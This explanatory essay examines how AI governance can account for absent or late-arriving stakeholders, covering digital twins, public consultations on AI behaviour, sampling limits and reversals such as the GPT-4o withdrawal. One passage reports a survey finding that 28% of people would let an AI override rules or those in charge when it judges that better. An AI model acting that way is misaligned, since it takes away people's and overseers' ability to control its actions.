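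The Aarau study used models that are now old and gave them fairly little information about each voter. Researchers have since built "digital twins", language models supplied with a long record of one person's answers. The best-known positive result comes from Joon Park and colleagues, who interviewed 1,052 people. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains that they compared each twin's accuracy on a large social survey with how consistently the person repeated their own answers two weeks later. Twins based on interviews reached 83% of the person's own consistency, and models given only demographic facts reached 74%.

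In a harder test, Peng, Gui and colleagues (*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, 2025) asked people who had already answered more than 500 questions to take part in 19 new studies, and had each person's digital twin answer the same questions. They measured accuracy by the size of the twin's errors, so guessing 6 when the person answered 5 on a seven-point scale scores 0.83. They also measured correlation, which is high when people who answer above average have twins that do too.

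| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Peng and colleagues found that adding hundreds of answers to demographic facts improved the twins' accuracy by only 0.002, a difference that chance could explain. The answers did help distinguish people from one another, but the correlation remained weak. The twins also varied less than real people and tended to follow stereotypes.

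A group's average answer is easier to predict, but a small survey can estimate it too. Peng and colleagues calculated that a twin-based estimate of the average was about as accurate as asking ten people. Once members of group D start to arrive, the city could probably learn as much from ten interviews as from a twin of every member.

Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* why a good average can mislead. If someone randomly shuffled the twins' answers among the participants, the average would stay the same, but a twin's answers would contain no information about its own person. Researchers can correct an average that is too high or too low by asking some real people, but this can't supply missing information about individuals. In the paper's tests, newer models and richer records improved some results but did not reliably reduce the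 number of people researchers needed to ask. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar pattern for personality tests, where many models stayed close to what people in general would answer, though GPT-4 did better for some traits.

The row of the table most relevant to absent stakeholders is the one where the model had no information about the person. Someone who will be born in 2060 has given no answers and has no job, income or political party. A model asked to speak for that person can only draw on what people have written so far, and its answer may sound as confident as a twin's.

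### When there is no record to check

People can discover errors in a delegate trained on someone's past votes. Researchers can hide some of the votes and test whether the delegate predicts them, and the voter can later overrule it. The system in *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) answered survey questions only when the model was at least 75% confident and passed the other 48.9% to the person it represented, which a stand-in for someone with no record cannot do.

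The city could still test the stand-in for group D. Before the group arrives, the designers could write down the stand-in's prediction of how members will rank the three rules, then compare it with what the members say. The result would come too late for the first decision, but it would help the designers judge how much to trust the next stand-in. They could also run a test immediately by treating group C as absent, building its stand-in without any of its answers, and checking the prediction against those answers. This would probably make the method look more accurate than it is, because group C already lives in the city and a model may have learned about people like its members.

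Directly testing a stand-in for future generations would take decades. Researchers could instead train a model only on text from before 1976 and see how well it predicts what people think about medical privacy today. Success would be encouraging, but the next fifty years may be unlike the period tested.

The decision can also spoil the test. If the city adopts the open rule because a stand-in predicts that people in 2060 will approve of it, their approval may show only that they have grown used to it. No test is possible for people whom a decision prevents from existing.

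Disagreement between stand-ins can reveal an error before the people they represent can be consulted. If two models with equally reasonable instructions recommend different rules on behalf of the same future people, at least one of them is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that both are right, because most language models learn from much the same text.

This makes it hard to justify giving an invented stand-in a deciding vote on a question like the disclosure rule. The case is stronger for interests that later people will almost certainly have, such as clean water or the ability to change a rule they dislike. To represent those interests, a stand-in needs little knowledge of individual preferences, but it needs enough power to make the people present listen.

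### The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales

A Welsh law passed in 2015 created a commissioner to guard the interests of future generations. It also requires ministers, councils, health boards and other public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions. The commissioner can advise these bodies, review how they make decisions and recommend changes. A body that receives a recommendation after a review must take all reasonable steps to follow it, unless it has a good reason not to or chooses another way to deal with the problem. It must also publish its response.

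The best-known test was a plan for a new stretch of the M4 motorway across wetlands near Newport, which would have cost more than a billion pounds. Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, told a public inquiry that the plan did not properly take account of future generations. The inquiry's inspector still recommended building the road. In June 2019 Mark Drakeford, the first minister, rejected it because of the cost, and added that he gave more weight to the environmental harm than the inspector had. Howe's intervention probably made that position easier to defend, but Drakeford might have cancelled the road without it.

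The commissioner could not have stopped the road if Drakeford had approved it. The courts have not made up for this weakness. When campaigners relied on the law to challenge the closure of a school, a High Court judge refused to hear the case and described the law's duty as general and aspirational. Some experimental evidence supports offices that only advise. Klaudijo Klaser, an economist at the University of Trento, told a seminar at the University of Graz about an experiment with 180 participants in which an advisory institution promoted sustainable choices without power to enforce them.

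Such an office also depends on the people it is supposed to restrain. Welsh ministers appoint the commissioner and fund the work. Israel's parliament created the post of commissioner for future generations in 2001, left it empty after the first commissioner's term ended in 2006, and later abolished it. A commissioner can consult young people, request forecasts and ask officials awkward questions, but people born in 2060 can't point out what the commissioner has misunderstood about them.

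### Letting a minority delay a law

Some of the Norwegian philosopher Kristian Skagen Ekeli's earlier work had considered reserved seats for future people. In 2009 he proposed a power that needs no special representative. A third of a country's legislators could delay a law until after the next election if they believed it could seriously harm future people. The same minority could also demand a referendum. The legislators would not need to know in detail what future people want, because they could act on the risk of serious harm.

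Under this rule, group B could have delayed the result of the city's first vote, because open beat consent by two groups to one and B had exactly a third of the votes. If the next election came a year later, group D would have arrived in time to vote, and open would have tied with consent instead of winning. The relatives would have gone without answers for that year. On the invented figures used earlier for the city's contract, the delay would be worthwhile if it had more than a 60% chance of revealing group D's view and leading the city to act on it.

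But group B also had its own reasons for ranking the open rule last. It could have invoked future residents without caring about them, and an observer would have struggled to tell whether it cared. Ekeli's rule limits the damage from such abuse because the minority can only postpone a law or put it to the public, though a determined minority could still do this to many laws in a row.

The rule also guards only against new laws. It would let a minority delay a carbon tax by claiming that the tax would impoverish later generations, but it would give nobody the power to force a vote on a carbon tax that the majority had never proposed. The delay helps people who arrive before the next election, as group D would. People born after that election still depend on its voters' concern for them.

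## What consultations on AI behaviour found and whom they missed

Once group D has moved to the city, its members can speak for themselves, but the designers can still fail to find them, ask them a useful question or act on the answer. Since 2023, AI companies and nonprofit groups have asked thousands of people how AI systems should behave. Researchers use the term participatory AI for efforts like these, which try to let the public help decide how companies build AI systems and how the systems behave.

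### Principles from a thousand Americans

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public control of technology, let members of the public write the principles for a language model. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region. Participants voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave, and after 30 votes they could add their own. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and requests that training could not meet, which left 275 statements.

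To choose among these, software sorted the participants into two opinion groups according to their votes. Each statement *s* then received a score for "group-aware consensus":

$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

The formula takes the share of each group that agrees with a statement and multiplies these shares. A statement that 90% of both groups accept scores 0.81. If everybody in the first group accepts it but only half of the second does, it scores 0.5, however large the first group is. Huang and colleagues kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own principles at the time, which put the cut-off at about 0.72.

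Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same. About half the ideas in the two lists overlapped, but the public put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, and the two models did equally well in tests of language and mathematics. The researchers did not directly measure whether either model followed its principles. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. The city faces such a conflict, because a list that favours both helpfulness and privacy does not settle what to tell the daughter.

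According to its March 2024 model card for Claude 3, Anthropic added a principle on respect for disability rights that came from the public's input in this experiment. But in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026), the Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore complains that a small internal team wrote the company's new constitution of January 2026 with input from a few outside experts and the model itself, but not from the public.

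The experiment left out everyone outside the United States. It also left out Americans who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because trials without this filter had produced poor data. In March 2023 only 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT, so the filter may have excluded a large minority. Many of those people have probably become users since, which would make them stakeholders who arrived after the decision.

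The scoring rule would give such latecomers a large influence if the software identified them as a separate opinion group. Suppose 90% of each of the two existing groups agree that an assistant should answer close relatives, so the statement scores 0.81 and passes. If group D joins as a third opinion group and only 20% of its members agree, the score drops to 0.16 and the statement fails, even if group D is tiny. But the software might place group D's members in one of the existing groups. If they made up a tenth of that group, agreement there would fall only from 90% to 83%, and the statement would still pass with a score of 0.75.

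### OpenAI's grants and its survey

In June 2023, 1,000 Americans ranked and submitted endings to a sentence about what they wanted to ensure when companies make AI safe for the public. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization*, OpenAI had agreed only to consider the results and respond to them.

The company also paid for outside experiments through its Democratic Inputs to AI programme, which funded 10 teams across 12 countries from nearly 1,000 applicants, according to *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026). *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that the teams built prototypes for collecting public views on AI and struggled with shifting opinions, biased selection of participants and polarised topics. Landemore, who advised the programme, writes that it never came close to what OpenAI's reach could support.

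OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of between 5 and 20 invented chatbot requests and explained their choices. Participants did not read OpenAI's rulebook, the Model Spec. A language model then ranked the same answers by applying the rulebook. Its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

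OpenAI's researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes and took them through internal review, which adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) gives examples. OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. Participants also wanted political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI rejected this because it could help someone manipulate voters on a large scale. They wanted erotica for consenting adults too, and OpenAI postponed that change.

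The survey excluded anyone who could not read English, although participants could write their explanations in their own language. OpenAI also did not show participants the final proposals, and it admits that it may have misinterpreted what they meant.

### Meta's forums and the Global Dialogues

Meta has worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab to run the longest series of consultations. The lab uses deliberative polling, in which a representative sample answers questions, discusses them in small groups and then answers again.

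| Date | Countries | Participants | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 32 countries | nearly 6,500 | Bullying in virtual reality |
| October 2023 | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States | 1,545 | Principles for AI chatbots |
| October 2024 | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | 887 | Personalised AI agents |
| November 2025 | India, United States | 503 | Uses of AI agents |

Meta's 2024 forum is the clearest case of an organiser going back for people it had missed. When Meta released the 2023 results, Broxmeyer (2024) promised a similar forum in several more countries, in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*. Meta held one six months later, partly to hear from the Global South (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*). But the new participants mostly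 discussed a new subject, how AI agents should treat them. The forum did not ask Nigerians to review the principles for chatbots that Germans and Americans had discussed a year earlier.

Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports broad support for personalised AI within limits. The Stanford Freeman Spogli Institute's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* finds that participants were less comfortable with agents that complete tasks on their own without making clear what they are doing. The discussions took place in English, Hindi, Turkish or Arabic, so a Nigerian who spoke only Hausa or a South African who spoke only Zulu presumably could not take part.

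Meta brought five other companies, including Microsoft and PayPal, into the 2025 forum. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* presents their involvement as a sign that firms across the industry are asking similar questions about how to govern agents.

The Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues are repeated online surveys of people around the world. One round accompanied the industry-wide forum and asked how far people would trust AI agents. In the project's *Democracy and AI*, 58% of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local elected representatives, and 28% thought an AI system should be able to override existing rules or the people in charge if it concludes that doing so would lead to a better outcome. Meta, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes have used the results, for example in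 planning which behaviours to test, but none of them has to follow participants' views. The surveys also miss people without internet access.

Anthropic's largest consultation so far surveyed only its own users. Over one week in 2025, it used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries about their hopes for AI. A patient who never opens the city's assistant would not appear in such a survey, however many languages it covered.

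### How much depends on who is asked

People seem to agree on general principles. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the typical gap between the share of people who agreed with a statement and the share who disagreed was about 75 percentage points. Consulting more groups would probably not overturn a principle such as honesty.

Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) test this more directly in *CoVal*. For each request, they listed what people wanted in an answer, using criteria that participants in OpenAI's survey had rated or written. For a question about universal basic income, one criterion was to cite evidence from real trials. They then had 685 of the original participants and 297 new ones from 31 countries rank fresh answers to 140 of the requests. When one answer fit a list better than another, participants preferred it a little over 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.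 The figure was similar for both groups.

That is mildly reassuring about people who join late. But the list predicts only six in ten of an individual's choices, which leaves plenty of disagreement within both groups. It predicted the crowd's combined ranking better, putting about 75% of pairs in the right order. As with the digital twins, the average was easier to predict than the individual, but the assistant's disclosures affect particular patients. Everyone in the study had also volunteered, so we can learn little from it about people who never sign up for surveys.

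How the organisers combine answers can matter as much as whom they ask. In the full version of Hitzig and colleagues' lists, a criterion's weight is proportional to its average rating times the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A concern that one participant wrote in and rated 10 therefore counts as much as one that 16 people rated 5 on average, since the fourth root of 16 is 2. The short version keeps at most four compatible criteria for each request, so the lone concern could easily disappear. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short version often reflects the dominant views in their sample.

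The PRISM dataset, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, provides stronger evidence for consulting widely. It links the backgrounds and stated preferences of 1,500 people from 75 countries to their ratings of 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Kirk and colleagues used it to argue that developers need to consider carefully who supplies the data that shape a model.

Wording can also have a large effect. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five American polls that each worded the question differently. The share of adults who said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down ranged from 55% to 77%. Timing and methods may explain some of that 22-point spread, but it is far larger than chance alone would produce in polls of normal size. If the city asks groups A, B and C one question and group D another, it may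 mistake the effect of the wording for a difference in values.

Asking more people would probably change little about whether an assistant should be polite, but it could change the result on the contested subjects where OpenAI's participants disagreed with its rulebook. Medical secrets seem closer to those subjects.

### Whether people change their minds

A consultation is also less useful if its answers soon go out of date. The best evidence on how deliberation changes people's answers comes from politics. In America in One Room, a 2019 deliberative poll that Stanford researchers helped run, Republican support for requiring undocumented immigrants to return home before applying to live in the United States legally fell from 79% to 40% after a weekend of discussion. Opinions shift that far on few questions, but a developer who surveys people for ten minutes cannot tell which ones.

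The forums on AI follow the same design. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* compares participants' views on chatbots before and after they deliberated. The news could also change people's views between the two surveys, so a good study needs a control group that answers both without deliberating. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll that used control groups. It brought together 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado to discuss that state's AI law. The margin of error for a group of 52 is about 14 percentage points either way, so the organisers could detect only very large shifts among Coloradans.

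Taking part can also affect people after the discussion ends. Participants in Meta's 2024 forum used AI tools more afterwards, and that experience may affect their views. In the Global Dialogues, 47% of participants said talking to chatbots made them feel more certain of their beliefs. Along with the experiments in which chatbots shifted users' moral views for weeks, these findings suggest that a city should record opinions early and ask again later.

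Almost nobody has checked whether people change their minds about AI behaviour. Hitzig and colleagues asked 685 people back and showed them the same requests, but with new answers to rank. This was sensible for testing the lists, but they could also have counted how many people had changed their minds if they had repeated some of the original comparisons. OpenAI concedes that its methods do not yet capture how principles shift over time.

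The teams in its grant programme reported that opinions shifted often, which could have two causes. A resident with no settled view may say "open" on Monday and "consent" on Tuesday. The city can deal with this by asking more people, or asking the same people several times, and averaging the answers. But if residents' views are moving steadily in one direction, an average over the past year will be wrong, and the city will need a new consultation.

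### What a sample can guarantee

When designers can't ask everyone, they can choose a smaller group so that the resulting system comes close to the one everyone's feedback would have produced. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) suggests several ways to choose that group. Designers could draw people by lottery in proportion to the groups in the population, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do. Stakeholders could elect representatives, or each could delegate their say to someone they trust. Developers had mostly recruited raters through online labour platforms instead.

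Conitzer and colleagues begin by assuming that the people whom the system will affect are known. If participants are chosen by lottery from a list of those people, anyone missing from the list cannot be chosen. In a footnote, they mention small children and animals and suggest that somebody else might have to represent them.

Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, works out how large a sample has to be. Each item in the sample is one randomly chosen person's yes-or-no answer on one randomly chosen issue. Designers want to know how often a candidate rulebook agrees with the population, but they can measure only how often it agrees with the sample. The two figures will differ by at most ε for every rulebook under consideration, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of answers |S| satisfies

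$$|S| \ge \frac{c}{\varepsilon^2}\,\text{VC}\left(\log \text{VC} + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

Here *c* is a constant, and VC (the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension) measures how flexible the set of rulebooks is. It is the largest number of issues on which the rulebooks can together produce every possible combination of answers. If designers can set ten yes-or-no rules independently, VC is 10. Flexibility matters because designers who search through enough rulebooks will find one that happens to suit the people they asked. Halving the permitted error requires slightly more than four times as many answers.

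A random sample of 1,000 people estimates the answer to a single question to within about 3 percentage points, whether it comes from a city or from the whole world. This is a good reason not to dismiss a consultation just because it reached a tiny fraction of humanity.

The guarantee covers only the population and issues that were sampled. OpenAI's participants all read English, so even a much larger survey of the same kind would guarantee nothing about people who don't. OpenAI also chose the requests that participants saw, so high agreement on those does not guarantee agreement on others.

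For absent stakeholders, a short calculation shows how little the sample can say. Let *p* be the share of all affected people whom the sample could not include, *u* the share of everyone else who approve of a rule, and *x* the unknown share of the missing people who approve. Overall approval is then

$$(1-p)\,u + p\,x, \qquad 0 \le x \le 1$$

If 80% of the city's present residents approve of the open rule and group D will make up a quarter of the population, eventual approval could be anywhere from 60% to 85%. Surveying every present resident would make *u* exact but would not narrow this range, because its width is *p*. If nine tenths of the people a decision affects have not been born, the same 80% approval gives a range of 8% to 98%. Narrowing the range requires a reason from outside the sample to think that the missing people resemble the people present.

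A random sample can miss small groups even when they are in the population. A sample of 1,000 has about a 37% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 0.1% of residents. It would include about ten members of a group that makes up 1%, too few to tell what most of that group wants. The city would have to deliberately invite extra members of small groups, and it can only do that if it knows the groups exist.

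Rules that protect minorities have the same limit. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for deciding which options a society should accept at all. Voters who make up a share *s* of the electorate can block an option if none of them finds it acceptable and they all prefer more than a share 1 − *s* of the available options to it.

Suppose each of the city's groups counts as one voter, and groups B and D find the open rule unacceptable. Before D arrives, B is a third of the electorate, so it can block the open rule only if it prefers more than two thirds of the options to it. B prefers exactly two of the three, so the open rule survives. Once D arrives, B and D together are half of the electorate, and the requirement falls to more than half of the options. They meet it, so together they can block the rule, which B could not do alone even though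 it had the same objection.

### Criticisms and the organisers' replies

Many critics think participation is often a token gesture. Work such as *The urban right to AI* (2026), which concerns cities, argues that an organisation can pick the contributions it likes while keeping control of the agenda and the product. That paper proposes giving residents an enforceable right to take part. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) examines how official documents from three public-sector AI projects describe what communities said, in words ranging from "feedback" and "concerns" to "opposition" and "refusal". The choice of word can affect how an organisation responds. If group D refuses to let the assistant discuss patients with relatives, and an official records "a concern about privacy", the city may think a clearer privacy notice will deal with it.

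Meta responded to such doubts in an interview with Democracy Technologies, saying that "the commitment is very real". It has also promised on its page about the forums to report periodically on how each one affects its decisions. This is weaker than promising to act on the results, but it gives outsiders something to check.

Critics also object that the organiser sets the agenda. Anthropic asked people how a chatbot should behave, OpenAI asked them to rank a chatbot's answers, and Meta asked how agents should treat their users. Most Americans in the polls that Hendrix compared wanted AI development to slow down, but none of the three consultations was designed to decide whether it should. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) argues that collective control depends on which design decisions are open to the public, at what stage, and how public input influences those decisions.

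Organisers have given participants some say in the content of consultations. Huang and colleagues wrote 21 statements to start the voting, but participants contributed most of the statements that remained, and the researchers doubt that their own statements affected the result much. In OpenAI's survey, people could write their own criteria for a good answer. But the organiser still decides how to count the votes. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 voters rank three options, and three respectable voting methods each produce a different winner from the same ballots.

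*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that Anthropic's experiment was a kind of majority rule, in which the principles most participants chose would also govern the rest. The objection is fair, but group-aware consensus partly addresses it by requiring each statement to have wide support in both opinion groups. It does not help someone who disagrees with most of their own group.

The results are also not binding. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* concludes that companies have explored democratic methods without meaningfully adopting them. OpenAI says in its account of the Model Spec that it is investing in public feedback to help keep humanity in control of AI. It has a reasonable argument for keeping the final decision. Participants ranked the answers to each request in isolation, and could not see what would happen if millions of people asked for political messages aimed at particular voters.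 The survey also did not include the targets of those messages, so a binding result could have harmed stakeholders who were not consulted.

But the same freedom lets a company ignore people merely because listening is inconvenient. As a middle course, the company could say beforehand which matters participants will decide, and publish a reason whenever it overrules them on the others. OpenAI has gone some way towards this by releasing its survey data and explaining in general terms why it set some proposals aside.

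*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) is one of two proposals from November 2026 for making consultation more continuous. It proposes that citizens keep drafting, testing and revising the principles for publicly controlled models. In the paper's simulation, the process held up when half of the citizens acted in bad faith, as long as three quarters of the deliberating body meant well. Regular revision would give groups that join late another chance to be heard, but the simulation did not test how the process works when people are missing.

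*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI agent interviews each participant and then represents them in a discussion with other agents. Organisers could include far more people this way, since an interview takes less time than a weekend of debate, but they would still miss anyone the agent cannot interview.

### A global citizens' assembly

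Some campaigners want to take these questions away from the companies altogether. The idea of consulting randomly chosen people from around the world about AI goes back at least to an argument published in Fortune (2023), which cited Meta's forums and a 2021 pilot climate assembly.

In her August 2026 essay, Landemore proposes a faster, three-stage version. First, the companies' chatbots would ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should and should never do, and produce a draft constitution within months. People would then discuss the draft with one another online. Finally, local and national assemblies would feed into a global assembly, which could approve, amend or replace the earlier text. The result would have no legal force, but she hopes it would gain influence over time, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did.

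Landemore accepts that the first draft would leave people out, but argues that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and later generations corrected the exclusion without discarding the constitutions. But American women waited more than 130 years for a constitutional right to vote. If companies trained powerful systems on the first draft, the correction might come too late to undo some of its effects.

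In September, Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, applied the idea to the speed of AI development. Leaders of several AI companies had just said they supported slowing down. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) compares them to hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, and one who expects the others to leave will go too. If the hunters can trust one another, nobody needs to force them to stay.

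The companies and the American and Chinese governments would therefore need assurance that their rivals were slowing down too. Outside evaluators could provide some of this assurance by inspecting the companies' systems. But Landemore and Tang point out that the companies themselves engage the evaluators and set the risk thresholds, which will hardly reassure a rival government. They want a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the companies and national governments.

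An assembly seems well suited to deciding how much risk people should accept for faster progress, which is a question of values. It is less clear that an assembly would reassure the US or Chinese government, which would have to trust both the selection of its members and the experts who advised them. An early assembly could also do harm if governments treated its verdict as final. A world assembly on the climate in the early 1970s might well have judged global warming a distant problem, and officials could have cited that verdict for years.

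A global lottery would also miss most small groups. In an assembly of 1,000 people drawn from 8 billion, a community of a million would have about a 12% chance of having even one member. This is a reason to combine the lottery with local meetings. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) suggested this in one of its five options for public participation, in which a core assembly chosen by lottery would work alongside assemblies that communities organised for themselves. A group that nobody had thought to invite could then organise its own assembly.

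The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign with Connected by Data as its interim secretariat, is trying to build such a system. It wants the United Nations to include community assemblies and global citizen deliberation in its work on AI. Its most likely route is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly set up in August 2025 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). The campaign launched a white paper in July 2026 and published recommendations for the next UN dialogue at the end of that month. It also scheduled workshops for September to design a toolkit for community assemblies. Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. The campaign has not yet secured a rule requiring anyone to act on the assemblies' decisions.

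### The odds for a late group

On the invented figures for the city's contract, waiting a year pays only if the chance of learning group D's view and acting on it is above 60%. If finding the group, understanding it and acting on its answer were independent and equally likely, each would need a chance of about 84%. (They are probably not independent, since an organiser who takes the trouble to find a group is more likely to listen to it.)

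Consultations have done best at finding people. Meta reached five countries a year after its first forum on chatbots, and Hitzig and colleagues added newcomers from 31 countries within months. But in both cases the organisers were looking for people they already knew they had missed. Understanding those people is harder, because the consultations included few people from each group, offered few languages and did not repeat their surveys. Still, a determined city could probably come to understand a group of its own residents.

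Acting on the answers is the weakest step. OpenAI adopted some of what its participants wanted but refused a request it considered risky, and Anthropic took at least one principle from its experiment. Neither company has published enough to calculate how often a group's wishes change a rule. A chance of 84% looks too optimistic for any organiser that has not committed beforehand to acting on the answers. Without that commitment, the city should not delay the assistant for a year in the hope that a consultation will settle the matter.

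The result is very different for current residents whom the first consultation missed. Anthropic interviewed nearly 81,000 people in a week, and Americans ranked risks for OpenAI in two weeks. If the city could reach the missing residents in a month, it would lose only a twelfth of the first year's benefit. On the same figures, a 10% chance of learning their view and acting on it would more than justify the delay, and even a city with a poor record of listening could manage that.

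## Cases in which a decision was reopened

If the city goes ahead before group D arrives, the group has to hope that somebody will change the rule later. Past reversals give some idea of how realistic that is. AI companies have undone some decisions within days of a complaint, while the United States took 77 years to abolish slavery, which its constitution had protected.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

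GPT-4o was the model most people got when they opened ChatGPT. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that users got no transition period. If they reopened an old conversation, a GPT-5 model continued it.

OpenAI had removed GPT-4o to spare people a confusing menu of models, but many users protested on Reddit. One said they relied on GPT-4o for creative work and emotional nuance, and that GPT-5 felt different enough to disrupt that work. The next day, Sam Altman replied on Reddit that OpenAI would bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers and watch how much they used it.

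When GPT-4o first returned, many Plus subscribers never saw the option to use it, and those who did lost it again on August 9, according to one user's *Timeline of events regarding the removal and brief return of GPT-4o*. A few days later, OpenAI made GPT-4o available by default to everyone with a paid plan. Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*.

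On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13. The company explained that users had asked for warmth and help with creative ideas, that its newer models had improved at both, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. "Plenty of notice" had turned out to mean 15 days. The release notes from OpenAI show longer warnings for two models that it retired later:

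| Removal from ChatGPT | Notice |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | none |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | 15 days |
| GPT-4.5, June 2026 | 30 days |
| o3, August 2026 | 90 days |

The protest therefore gave paying users about six more months with GPT-4o. OpenAI also credits users' feedback with shaping GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let people choose a friendlier tone. Restoring the model was easy because the company still had it and was still running it for software developers. Developers kept their access even after February, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, so OpenAI could also have reversed the second removal.

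Restoring the model could not undo the days users had spent without it, or any distress they had felt. Casey Fiesler, a professor whom Willison cites, thought the case was ethically complicated. A chatbot should be careful about giving life advice, but losing it without warning can hurt someone who already depends on its advice.

### Loud users and quiet ones

OpenAI restored GPT-4o to paying customers, and says it acted on feedback from "a subset of Plus and Pro users". Free users, who make up most of ChatGPT's user base, lost the model in August and did not get it back.

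The 0.1% is hard to interpret because OpenAI does not say whether it counted free users, who couldn't choose GPT-4o. Even 0.1% may be a lot of people. Willison put ChatGPT's weekly users at 700 million in August 2025, and 0.1% of that is 700,000.

Other people may have been better off without GPT-4o. Shortly before the GPT-5 launch, OpenAI admitted that the model sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Someone developing a delusion is unlikely to ask OpenAI to remove the model, and their worried relatives may not use ChatGPT at all. VentureBeat noted that bringing GPT-4o back could reinforce the intense attachments some users had formed. OpenAI may still have been right to restore the model, but it learned much more from the protests about the people who missed GPT-4o than about the people it had harmed.

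A company can also look for problems itself. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to another model, o4-mini, less than a week after releasing it, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content. A less visible mistake lasted longer: the company accidentally reduced GPT-5.2's thinking time on one setting on January 10, 2026, and did not restore it until February 4.

Monitoring finds only what it has been set up to detect. The city could easily count how often its assistant discloses a diagnosis, but that count would not show that group D considers the disclosures wrong.

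### Five revisions of OpenAI's rulebook

Rules can be reopened too. OpenAI published its first Model Spec in May 2024 and has rewritten parts of it many times. These are the main changes since September 2025:

| Date | Main changes |
|---|---|
| September 12, 2025 | Rules for agents, including one on limiting irreversible side effects; some changes from the public survey |
| October 27, 2025 | Guidance on delusions and mania; a rule against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance |
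| December 18, 2025 | Principles for users aged 13 to 17 |
| August 18, 2026 | Clearer rules on relationships with teenagers and on questions with false premises |
| October 29, 2026 | Reorganisation around five values; the rule on side effects becomes one that users can override |

OpenAI added principles for teenagers to its rules for models in December 2025, 19 months after the first version. Until then, teenagers had the same general protections as everyone else. OpenAI can apply the new principles to later conversations, but it can't change the answers teenagers had already received.

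The October 2026 revision of OpenAI's Model Spec matters most for irreversible decisions. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The revision's five values include faithfulness to human intent and minimising harm. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company also dropped most of its rules on style.

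*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the old and new texts and notes a smaller change. OpenAI had moved the rule on controlling side effects from "root" level, which no user or business can override, to a level that users can override. Mowshowitz regretted this, but according to an answer he got from an AI model, it made no practical difference because users could already authorise side effects.

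The change could matter more to people outside the conversation. A daughter can waive a protection against irreversible actions even when her father would bear the consequences. Another change in the same revision may give him some protection, because it makes the exposure of private information a more prominent concern of the root rules.

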